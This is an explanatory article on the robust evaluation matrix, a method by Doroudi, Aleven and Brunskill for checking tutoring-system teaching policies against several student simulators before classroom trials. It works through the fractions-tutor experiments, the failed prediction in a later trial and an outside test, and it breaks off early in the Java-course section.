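# Emma Brunskill and the robust evaluation matrix for teaching policies

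## Why a teaching policy can succeed in simulation and fail with students

The robust evaluation matrix is a method for estimating, before a trial with students, whether a new way of ordering learning activities is likely to teach them more. Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill proposed it in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) for use with intelligent tutoring systems, which are programs that set problems, respond to a student's answers and choose what the student does next.

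The hard part for a tutoring program is choosing what to do next. When a ten-year-old gets a question about equivalent fractions wrong, the program could set another question of the same kind, go back to the number line, play a video, or move on to addition. A rule that makes this choice from what the student has done so far is called a teaching policy (or "instructional policy" in research papers), and even a small tutor allows an enormous number of them. The reliable way to compare two policies is to teach one group of students with each and then test both groups. But such a trial is slow and expensive, and the new policy often turns out to be no better than the old one. If it is worse, the students taught with it have lost lesson time. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, list a personalised curriculum alongside medical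 treatment and advertising as settings where a bad policy "can be costly or dangerous".

Brunskill is a computer scientist who was at Carnegie Mellon University when this line of work began and later at Stanford. She works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing a series of actions to get a good overall result, and has applied it to teaching, among other problems. The abstract of *Robust Evaluation Matrix* describes large online courses as a high-stakes setting because an experiment there affects many real students. A researcher can enrol thousands of them with little effort, but that doesn't reduce the harm to students if the teaching policy is bad.

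Offline evaluation is appealing because it can estimate how well a teaching policy would do before anyone learns under it, using data already collected. Most such evaluations have relied on a student model.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Rollinson and Brunskill, in *From Predictive Models to Instructional Policies* (2015), describe a tutoring system as having two core parts, a student model and a policy. The student model is a statistical model of how a student's knowledge and answers change with practice, fitted to past data. The policy uses this model to choose the next activity.

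The standard example is Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. BKT treats each skill separately and assumes that a student either has learned it or has not. The program cannot observe which, so it must infer this from right and wrong answers. These are noisy evidence, since a student who lacks the skill may guess correctly and a student who has it may slip. BKT describes each skill with four probabilities: that a student has it at the start, that a student learns it at each practice opportunity (t), that a student who lacks it guesses correctly (g), and that a student who has it slips (s). The usual version also makes the simplifying assumption, stated in *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*, that students never forget.

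Write p for the current probability that the student has learned the skill. The probability that the next answer is right is then

P(correct) = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g

where the first term covers students who know the skill and do not slip, and the second covers lucky guessers. Once the answer comes in, Bayes' rule revises p:

- after a correct answer, p′ = p(1 − s) / P(correct)
- after a wrong answer, p′ = ps / (1 − P(correct))

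The student may also have learned something from doing the problem, so a last step sets the new p to p′ + (1 − p′)t.

If p = 0.4, g = 0.2, s = 0.1 and t = 0.15, the chance of a correct answer is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. After a correct answer, p′ = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, and the learning step raises this to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.7875. (A wrong answer would have left p at about 0.22.) A second correct answer in a row raises p to 0.952. The common policy with BKT is to keep setting problems on a skill until p reaches 0.95, so here it would move on after these two correct answers.

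A fitted BKT model can also generate artificial students. The computer first draws at random whether a student starts with the skill. For each problem, it then draws an answer using g or s, and draws whether the student learns from the problem. A student model used this way is a simulator, and a researcher can run any policy on as many simulated students as they like.

### Scoring a policy on its own model

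Researchers usually fitted a student model to past data, worked out which policy was best if students behaved exactly as the model described, and then used the same model to calculate how well that policy would do. This calculation gives the policy's expected cumulative reward, which is the average total of whatever the designers want (skills learned, say, or points on a final test) over a simulated student's whole course.

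A policy can succeed in simulation and fail with students because the same model is used to produce the policy and to test it. This would happen with the two-correct-answers rule if the students behind the estimate g = 0.2 had to type in their answers, while the new students pick from two options and so guess right half the time. With g = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, two correct answers bring p to only 0.78. Under the fitted model, about 95 of every 100 students who pass this point have learned the skill, but in the classroom only 78 have, and the program moves the other 22 on anyway. Running more simulations would not expose the gap, because every simulated student guesses at the old rate. This is model mismatch, a difference between the student model behind a policy and the way students (or another simulator) behave.

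A wrong value for g is a mild problem because better data would correct it. The form of the model can also be wrong, for example if it leaves out forgetting or the way practice on one skill can help with another. An optimiser makes such errors worse than they would be in ordinary prediction, because it searches for the policy with the highest score, and a policy can score highly either because it teaches well or because the model overestimates how much students learn from it. Random error has the same effect. If ten policies are equally good and the estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of one test point, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.5 points too high, and the researcher will pick that policy.

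Comparing several models by this score does not help much. Min Chi and colleagues built a tutor that taught physics through dialogue. They fitted several models, each using different features to describe a student's situation, found the best policy for each model, and preferred the policy with the highest expected cumulative reward. But each reward was calculated with a different model, so the preferred policy may simply be the one whose model overestimated the reward the most.

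In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (2014), Mandel, Liu, Brunskill and colleagues put the objection in statistical terms. Expected cumulative reward is a biased and inconsistent estimator of what a policy will achieve. Biased means that the estimate is off on average across all the datasets that could have been collected. Inconsistent means that the estimate may not converge to the true value even with unlimited data, which is the more serious problem. If the model has the wrong form, data from more students makes its fit more precise but doesn't correct the form.

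Choosing the model that predicts best may not avoid this problem. Mandel and colleagues fitted models with 5, 10, 15 and 20 hidden states to records from an educational game. Models with more states better predicted the behavior of players whose records had not been used for fitting. Yet when the researchers estimated the value of the policies without relying on any of the models, the policies from the 15-state and 20-state models scored lower than the policy from the 10-state model. Their explanation is that predictive accuracy measures how well a model predicts everything, including details that make no difference to what the tutor should do next.

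### The record of earlier experiments

In 2019, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reviewed the experiments that had compared a teaching policy derived from data with a baseline, the ordinary or simple policy that a new one has to beat. In over half of the experiments, a data-derived policy did significantly better than every baseline. The reviewers also looked at how the research teams had vetted their policies before the experiments.

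Several of the teams that found no significant difference had each relied on a single student model, which overestimated how well the new policy would work. The reviewers cite a 2010 experiment by Chi and colleagues, a 2014 experiment by Jonathan Rowe and colleagues, and their own experiment with a fractions tutor. Some of the successful teams had checked their policies in ways that did not depend on one model. In a 2014 experiment on foreign vocabulary, Robert Lindsey and colleagues picked the next item with a simple rule that earlier simulations had shown to be close to optimal under two different theories of memory. Mandel and colleagues chose their policy by importance sampling, which needs no student model.

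This fits the argument above, but it is a correlation across a handful of studies that differ in many other ways. Vocabulary is well suited to this kind of work because the items are nearly independent of one another and psychologists have studied forgetting for over a century. In the review, 11 of the 14 experiments of that type favoured the data-derived policy. Where one topic builds on another, as in most of school mathematics, the review found no experiment with a clear win. The choice of baseline also makes the results harder to interpret. Of the 24 studies that found a benefit, either overall or for weaker students only, 17 had compared the new policy only with random ordering or with other data-derived policies of no proven merit. About a third of the studies that found no benefit had used such weak baselines. Mandel and colleagues succeeded in keeping players going through a game,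 which is not quite the same as teaching them. The record is a reason to distrust a score from a single model, but it doesn't show how much a better check improves the odds of success.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can avoid errors from the student model by doing without one. It estimates a new policy's result by reweighting the recorded results of students who learned under an old policy. Suppose a coin flip decided whether each past student saw a video or a worked problem, and the new policy would always show the video. Each student who saw the video gets a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, the others get a weight of 0, and the average of the weighted results over all students estimates how the new policy would do.

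For a sequence of activities the principle is the same. The weight for student i is

wᵢ = (probability of i's sequence under the new policy) / (probability of i's sequence under the old policy)

and the estimate is the average of wᵢ times student i's result. The old policy must have left something to chance, with known probabilities, and it must sometimes have made each choice the new policy would make. Given that, the estimate is unbiased, and no assumption about how people learn comes into it.

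Mandel and colleagues showed that this can work. Their game, Refraction, teaches fractions by having players split laser beams to power spaceships. The policy chose the order of the game's concepts, each a set of two to four levels teaching one skill. They used importance sampling to compare many candidate policies on records of about 11,300 players who had met the concepts in random order, then ran a trial with 2,000 new players, 500 in each of four groups. Players given the adaptive policy that had looked best offline completed 32% more concepts after the first than players given either a random order or the designers' order, a gain of roughly one level per player. The designers' order did slightly worse than random, but not significantly so. All four groups' averages fell within the ranges that importance sampling had predicted.

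Refraction was a favourable case, though, because the policy chose a concept at only six points, and the rules about which concepts could follow which left 560 possible fixed orders. With 11,300 players, that is about twenty per order, before allowing for those who quit early. Longer sequences leave far fewer usable records. If the new policy is deterministic, a student's record counts only if the old policy happened to make every choice the new one would have made. If the old policy chose between two options with equal probability at each of 20 steps, that would happen for about one student in a million.

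A real tutor offers more than two options. In the data that Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill collected with their fractions tutor, the program drew most of the later activities at random, without replacement, from a pool of 130. The chance of any particular sequence of three is 1 in 130 × 129 × 128, or about 1 in 2.1 million, and pupils did far more than three. With records from 1,000 pupils, the estimate for a new policy would almost certainly be zero, because no pupil would have done the sequence of activities it would choose. If one pupil did match by chance, and scored 8 out of 16 on the final test, the estimated average for the policy would be about 17,000 points. The method is still unbiased, because the rare, absurdly high estimates balance the many zeros, but that doesn't help someone who has to choose a policy using one dataset.

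Mandel and colleagues partly addressed this problem by weighting each reward using only the choices made up to that point, since later choices cannot affect it. This helps in a game that gives rewards after each concept, but not when the result that matters is a test at the end. They warned that judging policies over long sequences would take a very large amount of randomised data. The difficulty remains in *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026), which derives policies from records without a simulator but treats each choice of activity on its own. According to the paper, extending the approach to whole sequences would take substantially more data and computation.

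Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill found importance sampling of little use for a tutor that sets dozens of problems in a row, so they went back to simulators, this time using several at once.

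## How the matrix works, and the two cases it was first tried on

The robust evaluation matrix (REM) is a table with one row for each simulator and one column for each teaching policy. Each cell holds the average result, usually a predicted test score, for simulated students taught with that policy in that simulator. If a policy does well in every simulator, its good result is less likely to come from a mistake in one of them.

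### Filling in the table

The researcher first fits several student models to records from students who have already used the tutor. The models should all be plausible but make different assumptions about learning. For example, BKT treats each skill separately, so it would make sense to add a model in which knowing one skill helps with the next.

The researcher then assembles the candidate policies. They can optimise a policy on one of the fitted models or write a rule themselves, and they also include the baseline policy. The computer runs every policy on every simulator. The simulator produces a student's answer, the policy uses it to choose the next activity, and this repeats until the end of the course.

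Some policies need their own student model to interpret the answers. They keep that model whichever simulator produces the answers, so any mismatch between the two affects the result. The two-correct-answers rule from the BKT example would lead to lower test scores in a simulator whose students guess more often.

Each simulated student needs a test score at the end. Some simulators can generate the student's answers to the test questions. For others, the researcher fits a reward model, a regression that predicts the score from the student's final state. The average score over many simulated students, V(i, j), goes in the cell for simulator i and policy j. Simulating more students makes V(i, j) more precise but doesn't correct any errors in the simulator, which is why the table includes more than one simulator, each in its own row.

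The cell that pairs a policy with the model it was derived from contains the score that researchers used to rely on. The other cells in the column show how the policy performs if students behave differently from that model. According to *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, the point of the method is to separate the model used to derive a policy from the models used to evaluate it.

### Reading the table

Here is an invented example, with average posttest scores out of 16. Policy A scores highest in simulator 1. Policy B is the baseline. Policy C is a simple hand-written rule, not optimised on any simulator.

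| | Policy A | Policy B (baseline) | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Simulator 2 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| Simulator 3 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 8.6 |

A researcher who had only simulator 1 would pick A, which beats the baseline there by 2.5 points. Under simulators 2 and 3, A is the worst of the three. C beats the baseline in every row, though by only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

On the strict reading of the matrix, policy j is better than policy k only if V(i, j) > V(i, k) for every simulator i. By this rule C is better than B, but A can't be ranked against either, because it is better under simulator 1 and worse under the other two. Only cells in the same row are compared, since one simulator may give higher scores than another regardless of the policy.

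Averaging each column would be simpler, but a single inflated cell can then decide the result. In this example the averages are 8.87 for A, 8.33 for B and 8.90 for C, so A is well above the baseline and almost level with C. If simulator 1 had overestimated A a little more and given it 11.3, A would have had the highest average, but the result under the strict rule would have been the same.

The drawback of this strict rule is that adding a simulator can only remove rankings. A single bad simulator can keep a better policy from being ranked above a worse one, and with enough different simulators, there may be no ranked pairs left.

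The authors also use a looser reading, in which a policy that does better under many models deserves more confidence than one that does better under a single model. On this reading, B looks better than A in the example because it wins two of the three rows. But the looser reading sets no threshold for how many models are enough, and the number of wins depends on which models the researcher included. If the researcher had left out simulator 2, A and B would have one row each. Two nearly identical simulators would still count as two separate rows.

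A rule for deciding which simulators belong in the table would help. *RankCert* (2026), a recent proposal for choosing between tutoring policies, admits a kind of simulator only if it has passed checks on how well it predicts students' responses. The researchers settle which kinds pass before they compare any policies, so they can't drop an inconvenient row later. Two kinds of simulator can both predict responses adequately and still rank the same policies differently, so the procedure is allowed to name no winner.

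### When the simulators share an assumption

If several simulators rank C above B, that ranking does not depend on how they differ, but it may still depend on something they share.

Suppose none of the three simulators includes forgetting. A policy that finishes each topic before starting the next could then beat one that keeps returning to old topics in every row of the table. But real pupils tested a few weeks later might do better with the second policy. Adding more simulators that leave out forgetting would make the table look more convincing but wouldn't correct the mistake.

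The simulators used to test a policy can be very similar to one another, as they were in a check in *EVOL* (2026), a system for recommending sequences of learning material. The researchers trained their policies on a deep knowledge tracing model, a neural network that predicts a student's next answer from earlier ones. They then tested the policies on four more such models with the same architecture and settings, each trained from a different random starting point on a different part of the data. All five models predicted answers about equally well, but they agreed only moderately on how each student's mastery of the concepts developed, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Every method in the comparison did worse on the new models than on the original.

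So even this mild change exposed some overfitting to one simulator. A policy that still does well after the change does not depend on the quirks of one training run. It could still depend on an error common to all deep knowledge tracing models, and the researchers describe the test as limited to that family. A matrix is more informative if its rows come from different theories of learning.

Some assumptions lie outside the student model. Whoever runs the simulation must decide how many activities each student will do and which students to imitate, and may make the same choices for every row. One such choice mattered in the experiment that led the authors to develop REM.

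### The first fractions experiment

The Fractions Tutor is a web-based tutoring system for fourth and fifth graders, aged about nine to eleven. The version used in the study covered making and naming fractions, equivalence and comparison, and addition. It had 155 activities, including single problems, groups of problems, and videos followed by conceptual questions.

The activities were also meant to support different ways of learning, drawn from a theory by Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues. Some helped pupils make sense of an idea, some helped them work out and refine a rule from practice, and some built fluency. The theory includes no strong guidance on how to order these types. The authors hoped to find a good order by deriving a policy from data, and to learn something about the theory as well. At each step the policy chose one particular activity from the whole set, rather than a topic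 or a type of activity, which would have left only a few options. The authors later described this as the more ambitious route.

The data came from over 1,000 pupils in several schools. They took a pretest, used the tutor for several sessions at their own pace, and then took the same test again. The first 26 activities covered material that the researchers thought everyone should see before moving on, and their order was random except that prerequisites came first. After that the order was fully random. This was a compromise, because a sensible order is better for the pupils who supply the data, while a random one shows more about what each activity does at different stages.

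Brunskill and her colleagues fitted a model to these data with G-SCOPE, a method that Assaf Hallak and colleagues had published in 2015. The model describes a student's state as a set of separate features, such as the skills the student has, and assumes that the change in each feature depends on only a few of the others. G-SCOPE works out these dependencies from the data. In principle, the model could therefore represent things that ordinary BKT cannot, such as a student learning to add fractions more easily after understanding equivalence. Brunskill and her colleagues used the model to derive two adaptive policies, whose choices depend on how the student has done so far.

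They then ran an experiment with over 300 pupils, each working under one of five policies, which included the adaptive ones and more than one baseline. One baseline set only problems meant for working out and refining rules, the standard kind in many tutoring systems. It cycled through several problems on making and naming fractions, several on equivalence and comparison, and several on addition, picking problems at random within each topic.

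In *Where's The Reward?*, a set of slides on this line of research, Doroudi gives predicted and actual posttest scores for an adaptive policy and a spiralling baseline. Before the experiment, simulation on the G-SCOPE model predicted an average of 9.1 out of 16 for the adaptive policy and 5.9 for the baseline. Pupils averaged 4.9 with the adaptive policy and 5.5 with the baseline, and the experiment found no significant difference between any of the five policies.

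The predicted gain of 3.2 points was very large. The slides give a spread of 2.6 points for the real scores. If this is a standard deviation, the predicted gain is about 1.2 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. An experiment of this size would almost certainly have detected such a gain. If the pupils were divided evenly, with about 60 under each policy, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 0.5 points, and the true effect would probably lie between 1.5 points worse than the baseline and 0.3 points better. This rough calculation ignores differences between classes, but a gain of 3.2 points is far outside that range.

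### The matrix for the fractions experiment

After the experiment, the researchers simulated the same two policies on BKT and on deep knowledge tracing. The table below shows the real results alongside the scores that Doroudi reports.

| | Baseline | Adaptive policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-SCOPE model | 5.9 | 9.1 | +3.2 |
| BKT | 6.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 9.9 | 8.6 | −1.3 |
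| Real pupils | 5.5 | 4.9 | −0.6 |

The adaptive policy has a large advantage only under the model it came from. The advantage almost disappears under BKT and becomes a disadvantage under deep knowledge tracing. On the strict reading, neither policy ranks above the other, and a researcher who saw this table in advance would have had good reason to doubt the adaptive policy. Doroudi's slides add an imaginary "Awesome Policy" that scores 16 under all three models to show what a robust policy would look like.

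The table would have been a less clear warning on the looser reading, because the adaptive policy wins in two of the three rows and its average advantage is 0.8 points. Without the deep knowledge tracing row, it would have beaten the baseline under every model and passed the strict test too. The drop from 3.2 points to 0.5 might still have made a careful researcher suspicious, but the policy fails the strict test only because of that row, which the authors added when they already knew how the experiment had turned out. Deep knowledge tracing was a reasonable model to include, since it was already well known by then, but someone filling in the table before the experiment might have stopped at two rows.

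It would also have been hard to tell in advance which simulator to trust. The G-SCOPE model was the most accurate about the baseline, with an error of 0.4 points, and the least accurate about the adaptive policy, with an error of 4.2. A researcher who checked it against pupils taught under the baseline would have found nothing wrong. Deep knowledge tracing overestimated the baseline by 4.4 points, the largest error in the table, yet it was the only simulator that put the two policies in the same order as the real averages. That may be luck, since the real difference was not significant. All three simulators overestimated both policies, so none could have forecast the actual scores accurately. The matrix did provide evidence about how much the comparison depended on the model.

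The researchers later found a problem unrelated to the choice of student model. Their simulations before the experiment had assumed that every pupil would do 40 problems, but in the classroom pupils had limited time, and the number they finished depended on the policy. Pupils under the baseline policy that set only one type of problem finished about 48 on average, while the average under each of the other policies was 28 or fewer. This was at least partly because the baseline's type of problem tended to take the least time.

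The simulation had therefore assumed at least 12 more problems per pupil than the average pupil on the adaptive policies completed, and about 8 fewer than pupils on the baseline did. The authors suggest that the extra practice could explain why this baseline did as well as the others despite its lack of variety. They also note that letting the number of problems vary between simulated pupils as it had in the earlier data would have produced similar results. The simulation needed a different distribution for each policy. If every row of a matrix assumes 40 problems, the rows can agree and still share this error, however different the student models are.

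### The concept-learning task

The example in which new policies did help comes from an earlier study by Anna Rafferty, Brunskill, Thomas Griffiths and Patrick Shafto, published in 2016. Learners had to work out an unknown concept from examples. In one task, the Number Game, the concept is a set of numbers, such as the multiples of seven or the numbers between 64 and 83, and the learner sees which numbers belong to it and which do not. In another, each of the letters A to F stands for a number from 1 to 6, and the learner has to work out which number each letter stands for from equations such as A + B = 5. Neither task has much educational value in itself. The researchers wanted to know whether psychological models of learning could help a computer teach people a concept quickly.

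They used three models of the learner. In the simplest, the learner has one concept in mind at a time. When an example contradicts it, the learner switches at random to a concept that fits the example, favoring ones that seemed plausible from the start. The second model gives the learner some memory of earlier examples, and the third has the learner track how probable every concept is.

A made-up example shows why the choice of model matters to the teacher. Suppose the concept is the prime numbers, and the learner thinks it is equally likely to be the primes, the odd numbers or the numbers below 10. The teacher first shows that 15 is not in the set, which rules out the odd numbers, and then that 4 is not in the set, which rules out the numbers below 10. A learner who keeps track of all three possibilities now knows that the concept is the primes.

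A learner with no memory might not have the right concept after two examples. At the start, this learner has a one in three chance of having each concept in mind. The first example, 15, makes a learner who is thinking of the odd numbers switch to one of the other two concepts, so the primes and the numbers below 10 now each have a chance of 1/2. The second example makes a learner who is thinking of the numbers below 10 switch, but this learner has forgotten about 15 and is as likely to choose the odd numbers as the primes. The chance of having the right concept, the primes, is then 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Showing 15 again would raise it to 7/8.

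A policy that stops after two examples is therefore perfect under one model but fails a quarter of the time under another. Repeating an example wastes time under the first model but helps under the second. Simulating each policy under several models would reveal this before anyone tried the policies on people.

Rafferty and colleagues used each model to plan a teaching policy. As with BKT, the computer had to infer the learner's state from the answers. The researchers simulated the policies under all three models and tested every policy on people. The planned policies generally did better than choosing activities at random, but no single planned policy beat the baselines on every task.

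*Robust Evaluation Matrix* uses a concept-learning task from this earlier work to show how the method could detect a policy that is likely to help. The human results support this for the broad comparison between planned and random teaching. They give less support for using simulations to find the best policy. A policy that worked on one task did not always work on another, so a new task would need its own matrix.

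This was also an easier problem than teaching fractions. The concepts were artificial, so learners had not met them in class, and psychologists had been developing models of this kind of learning since at least the early 1960s. The three models made different assumptions about memory, so their agreement was more informative than agreement between three versions of one model. But all three assumed that a learner chooses from a set of possible concepts specified by the researchers. That is reasonable for a number puzzle, but listing everything a ten-year-old might believe about fractions would be much harder.

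As with the fractions experiment, the authors knew the human results before they presented this case as an example of REM. They had less freedom to pick the rows, because the three models came from the original study. But they could choose the study, and one in which the new policies had generally worked was a natural choice for a positive example. Neither case shows how often the matrix would be right about an experiment that had not yet been run. For their second experiment with the fractions tutor, the authors filled in the matrix first and used it to choose the new policy.

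## The classroom trial in which the matrix's prediction failed

After their first experiment with the Fractions Tutor, the researchers looked for a policy that would beat one of its baselines. That baseline set only one type of problem and gave twelve from each topic in turn before returning to the first topic. Pupils had finished more problems under it than under any other policy, so this time the researchers included time in the simulations. They published the results in 2019.

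### A policy built around time

In the new simulations, the computer chose how long a simulated pupil spent on each problem by drawing at random from real pupils' times in the earlier data. A simulated pupil who got quick problems would therefore finish more of them.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers tried a simple policy that ordered problems by the average time pupils had spent on them, quickest first, regardless of how each pupil answered. In the matrix, this policy beat the baseline under various student models, but not all.

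One drawback was that problems with similar average times were often similar in content, so a pupil could get several of the same kind in a row. The researchers therefore added a rule that used BKT to skip a problem if the pupil had probably mastered every skill in it, with a threshold of 0.9 for each skill. If a problem needed two skills and BKT gave probabilities of 0.95 and 0.7, the pupil would still get it. This rule made the policy adaptive, and its predicted scores were considerably better than the baseline's under many models, including some under which the version without skipping had done worse than the baseline.

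Such a policy would do well in simulation because, in BKT, any problem on a given skill is equally likely to teach it, whether the problem takes one minute or ten. If lesson time is fixed, a policy can raise the final score by fitting in more problems and skipping those on skills the pupil already has. This works in a classroom only if quick problems teach about as much as slow ones and stay quick when they come first.

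### More rows for the matrix

The researchers now had records from the original data collection and the first experiment. The two sets came from different pupils in different years, so the researchers fitted the same student models to each set separately. They also fitted models to particular groups of pupils within the data, and tried drawing the problem times from different groups.

The models predicted that the new policy would beat the baseline by 0.31 to 2.23 points out of 16, and most predicted a gain of at least one point. Because every predicted gain was above zero, the policy passed the strict rule.

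The researchers used the matrix both while designing the policy and to judge the finished version, which created some risk of overfitting. If a researcher keeps changing a policy until it wins in every row, the policy may end up exploiting errors that the rows share. The researchers describe only one such change, the skipping rule, and they had a sensible teaching reason for it.

### The trial with 220 pupils

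The researchers then tried the policy on 220 fourth and fifth graders, using the same design as before. The table gives the average scores out of 16. Subtracting the gain from the posttest score gives the pretest score.

| | Baseline | New policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretest | 6.80 | 6.42 | −0.38 |
| Posttest | 8.12 | 7.97 | −0.15 |
| Gain | 1.32 | 1.55 | +0.23 |

The new policy was slightly behind on the posttest and slightly ahead on gains, and the authors found no significant difference.

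How strongly this counts against the prediction depends on how much the scores varied. The paper gives no standard deviation for this trial. If it was 4 points and each policy had 110 pupils, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(1/110 + 1/110), or about 0.54, and the 95% margin is about 1.06 points. The posttest result is then compatible with a true effect from 1.21 points worse than the baseline to 0.91 points better. That counts against the advantage of one point or more that most of the models had predicted, but not against the lowest prediction, 0.31 points. If the standard deviation was 2.6, as Doroudi reports for the first experiment, the upper limit falls to 0.54, which is still above 0.31.

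The posttest comparison slightly disadvantages the new policy because its pupils started lower. If gains also had a standard deviation of 4 points, the range for the difference in gains would run from −0.83 to 1.29, which includes one point. With a standard deviation of 2.6, the upper end would be 0.92, just below one point. So the trial is strong evidence against a two-point advantage and weaker evidence against a one-point advantage.

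The lack of significance is only weak evidence against a true advantage. With a standard deviation of 4, a trial of this size would miss a true one-point advantage more than half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.31 points, the low end of the prediction, the trial would have needed about 2,600 pupils under each policy, which made testing it impractical.

### Different pupils

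One of the authors' explanations is that the pupils in this trial were quite different from those in the earlier data. The scores support this. In the first experiment, pupils taught with the baseline averaged 5.5 on the posttest. In the second, pupils averaged more than 6 before using the tutor, apparently on the same test.

Pupils who know more at the start have less to gain from extra practice. In BKT, one more problem raises the probability that a pupil has learned a skill by (1 − p)t on average, where p is the current probability and t is the chance of learning the skill from one problem. With t = 0.15, the gain is 0.09 for a pupil at p = 0.4 and 0.045 for a pupil at p = 0.7. A policy whose main advantage is extra practice would help the second pupil about half as much.

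The researchers had tried to allow for such differences by fitting models to groups within their data, and the new policy had still come out ahead. Only after the prediction failed in the trial, when they looked more closely, they found that the predicted advantage was much smaller for pupils from one school district. This shows that the prediction depended on the pupils. In any case, a matrix can include only the kinds of pupils who are in the records.

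Later research gives some support to the idea that a policy can suit one group of students and not another. In *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied tutoring software for a college probability course. Their method sorted students into four groups by their first actions in the software and chose one of four policies for each group. Most of the 140 students in the test semester were in two groups that did fairly well whichever policy they had. The other two groups were students who rushed from question to question and students who overused hints. Under the policies chosen for their groups, their average learning gains, adjusted for how much they had left to learn, were 24.0 and 31.7. Under the policy that other methods had chosen for everyone, the averages were −11.7 and −19.9.

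These differences are large, but the two low-performing groups had only 12 and 6 students. The tutor had also assigned policies at random, so the researchers could only compare students who happened to receive the policy in question. The 95% range for the −19.9 figure is −72.1 to 32.4. In *Get a Head Start*, Gao, Yang and Chi argue from work on the same tutor that choosing one policy for a whole population may not suit education.

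*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found less reason to treat students differently. It compared hints and other help that an online science tutor gave after a wrong answer. Some help worked better for some students than for others, but the differences may often be too small for a personalised policy to do better than giving everyone the help that works best on average.

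Aleven and Brunskill have since worked on a related question about human tutors. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, had tutors approach the weaker half of 635 students and wait for the stronger half to ask for help. Near the dividing line, the two approaches worked about equally well. Students whom the tutors approached improved more on average, especially those well below the line, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .065). None of these studies is about the order of fraction problems, so the change of pupils remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the failed prediction.

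### The same mistake in every row

The authors think that the order of the problems may have mattered even more. In every simulator, a problem was assumed to take as long in the new order as it had in the old data. But pupils in the earlier studies had typically done the quick problems after many others, and that practice may have made those problems quicker. In the trial, problems that came early took pupils much longer than the same problems did in the first experiment or under the baseline.

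The larger of the two datasets could hardly have shown this, because its pupils reached most activities only after doing 26 others. It therefore had almost no record of how long those activities would take a beginner.

Sorting by average time makes the issue worse. A problem may have a low average time because it is short, or because most pupils had practised something similar first. The policy moves it to the front either way, so pupils may have to do it without that practice.

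An invented example shows why more student models would not have helped. Suppose pupils have 100 minutes with the tutor. In the old data, the new policy's problems took 2 minutes each on average and the baseline's took 2.5, so simulated pupils finish 50 problems under the new policy and 40 under the baseline. If all problems teach equally well, any student model in which practice helps will predict more learning under the new policy. BKT and deep knowledge tracing might predict different gains from the ten extra problems, but adding more models with the same times would not change which policy ranks higher. Now suppose the new policy's problems really take 3 minutes each when they come early. Real pupils would then finish only 33 problems under the new policy and would learn more under the baseline.

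The matrix needed a row in which the time for a problem depended on how much the pupil had already done. Even increasing the time for early problems by half would have shown whether the new policy's lead depended on speed. Drawing the times from another group of pupils would not expose the error if that group had also met the problems late.

The authors had introduced this assumption while correcting another one. When every simulated pupil did 40 problems, a policy gained nothing by choosing quick ones. Once the simulation included time, quick problems became valuable, and the authors built a policy that relied on a part of the simulation they had not yet tested.

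Importance sampling would at least have given a warning. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* notes that when a new policy differs greatly from the one that produced the data, different methods give conflicting estimates and fewer records contribute much to the estimates. A simulator, by contrast, will produce a score for any order of problems, even one that no pupil has followed. The same paper recommends that tutors deliberately vary their choices while collecting data, which here would have meant giving some of the quick problems to beginners.

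It is still unclear how much of the shortfall was due to time. The paper gives no figures for the slowdown and doesn't report rerunning the matrix with the times from the new trial. If the predicted advantage had disappeared in such a rerun, the time explanation would be much stronger.

### The authors' defence

The authors argue that a failed prediction can still be useful because it shows researchers what their models leave out. They suggest that researchers could better predict how long students will spend on each problem, or that the policy could adjust during lessons. If a pupil is slower than average on one type of problem, the policy would then take this into account when choosing the next.

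This defence is fair but limited. The lesson about time is specific, and another team could use it before running a trial. The matrix also helped a little with the diagnosis. If a policy fails after winning under only one student model, the mistake is probably in that model. Here the policy had won under many models, which made it more likely that the mistake was in something they shared.

But most of the lesson came from the trial. The tutor's records would have shown that early problems were slow even without the matrix. The defence would also apply to almost any failure, since researchers can usually find something their models left out. A proper test would be to correct the times, make a new prediction and check it with new pupils.

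The failure also weakens the claim that the matrix can pick better policies. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* presented the method as a way to detect both policies that may work with real students and policies that may not. Unlike in that paper's two cases, the authors made this prediction before they knew the result, and the policy they chose did about as well as the baseline. A single trial can't show how often the matrix would be wrong, and a small benefit remains possible. But by the authors' own figures, the policy had come out ahead under every model, so their confidence in it was based on agreement among the models that one wrong assumption about time could have produced.

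The failed prediction is less of a problem for using the matrix as a warning. Poor performance under one plausible model is a reason to doubt a policy, even if all the other models share a mistake.

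## A test by outside researchers, and other ways to choose a policy before a trial

Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill chose the cases in their own papers. Three outside researchers, Wang, Sahebi and Brusilovsky, later tried the matrix on records from a Java course, using an implementation Doroudi gave them. They reported in *MOCHI* (2021), a paper in the CEUR Workshop Proceedings, that the matrix could not rank any of the five policies they compared. They concluded that simulators are an unreliable way to evaluate teaching policies and proposed a method that doesn't use them.

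### The matrix on a Java course

The records came from 86 students at the University of Pittsburgh, who practised with 103 online questions about short pieces of code. An expert had put the topics in order, from variables to wrapper classes. Students could pick any question but usually followed the order on the screen. They took a test before the course and another at the end.

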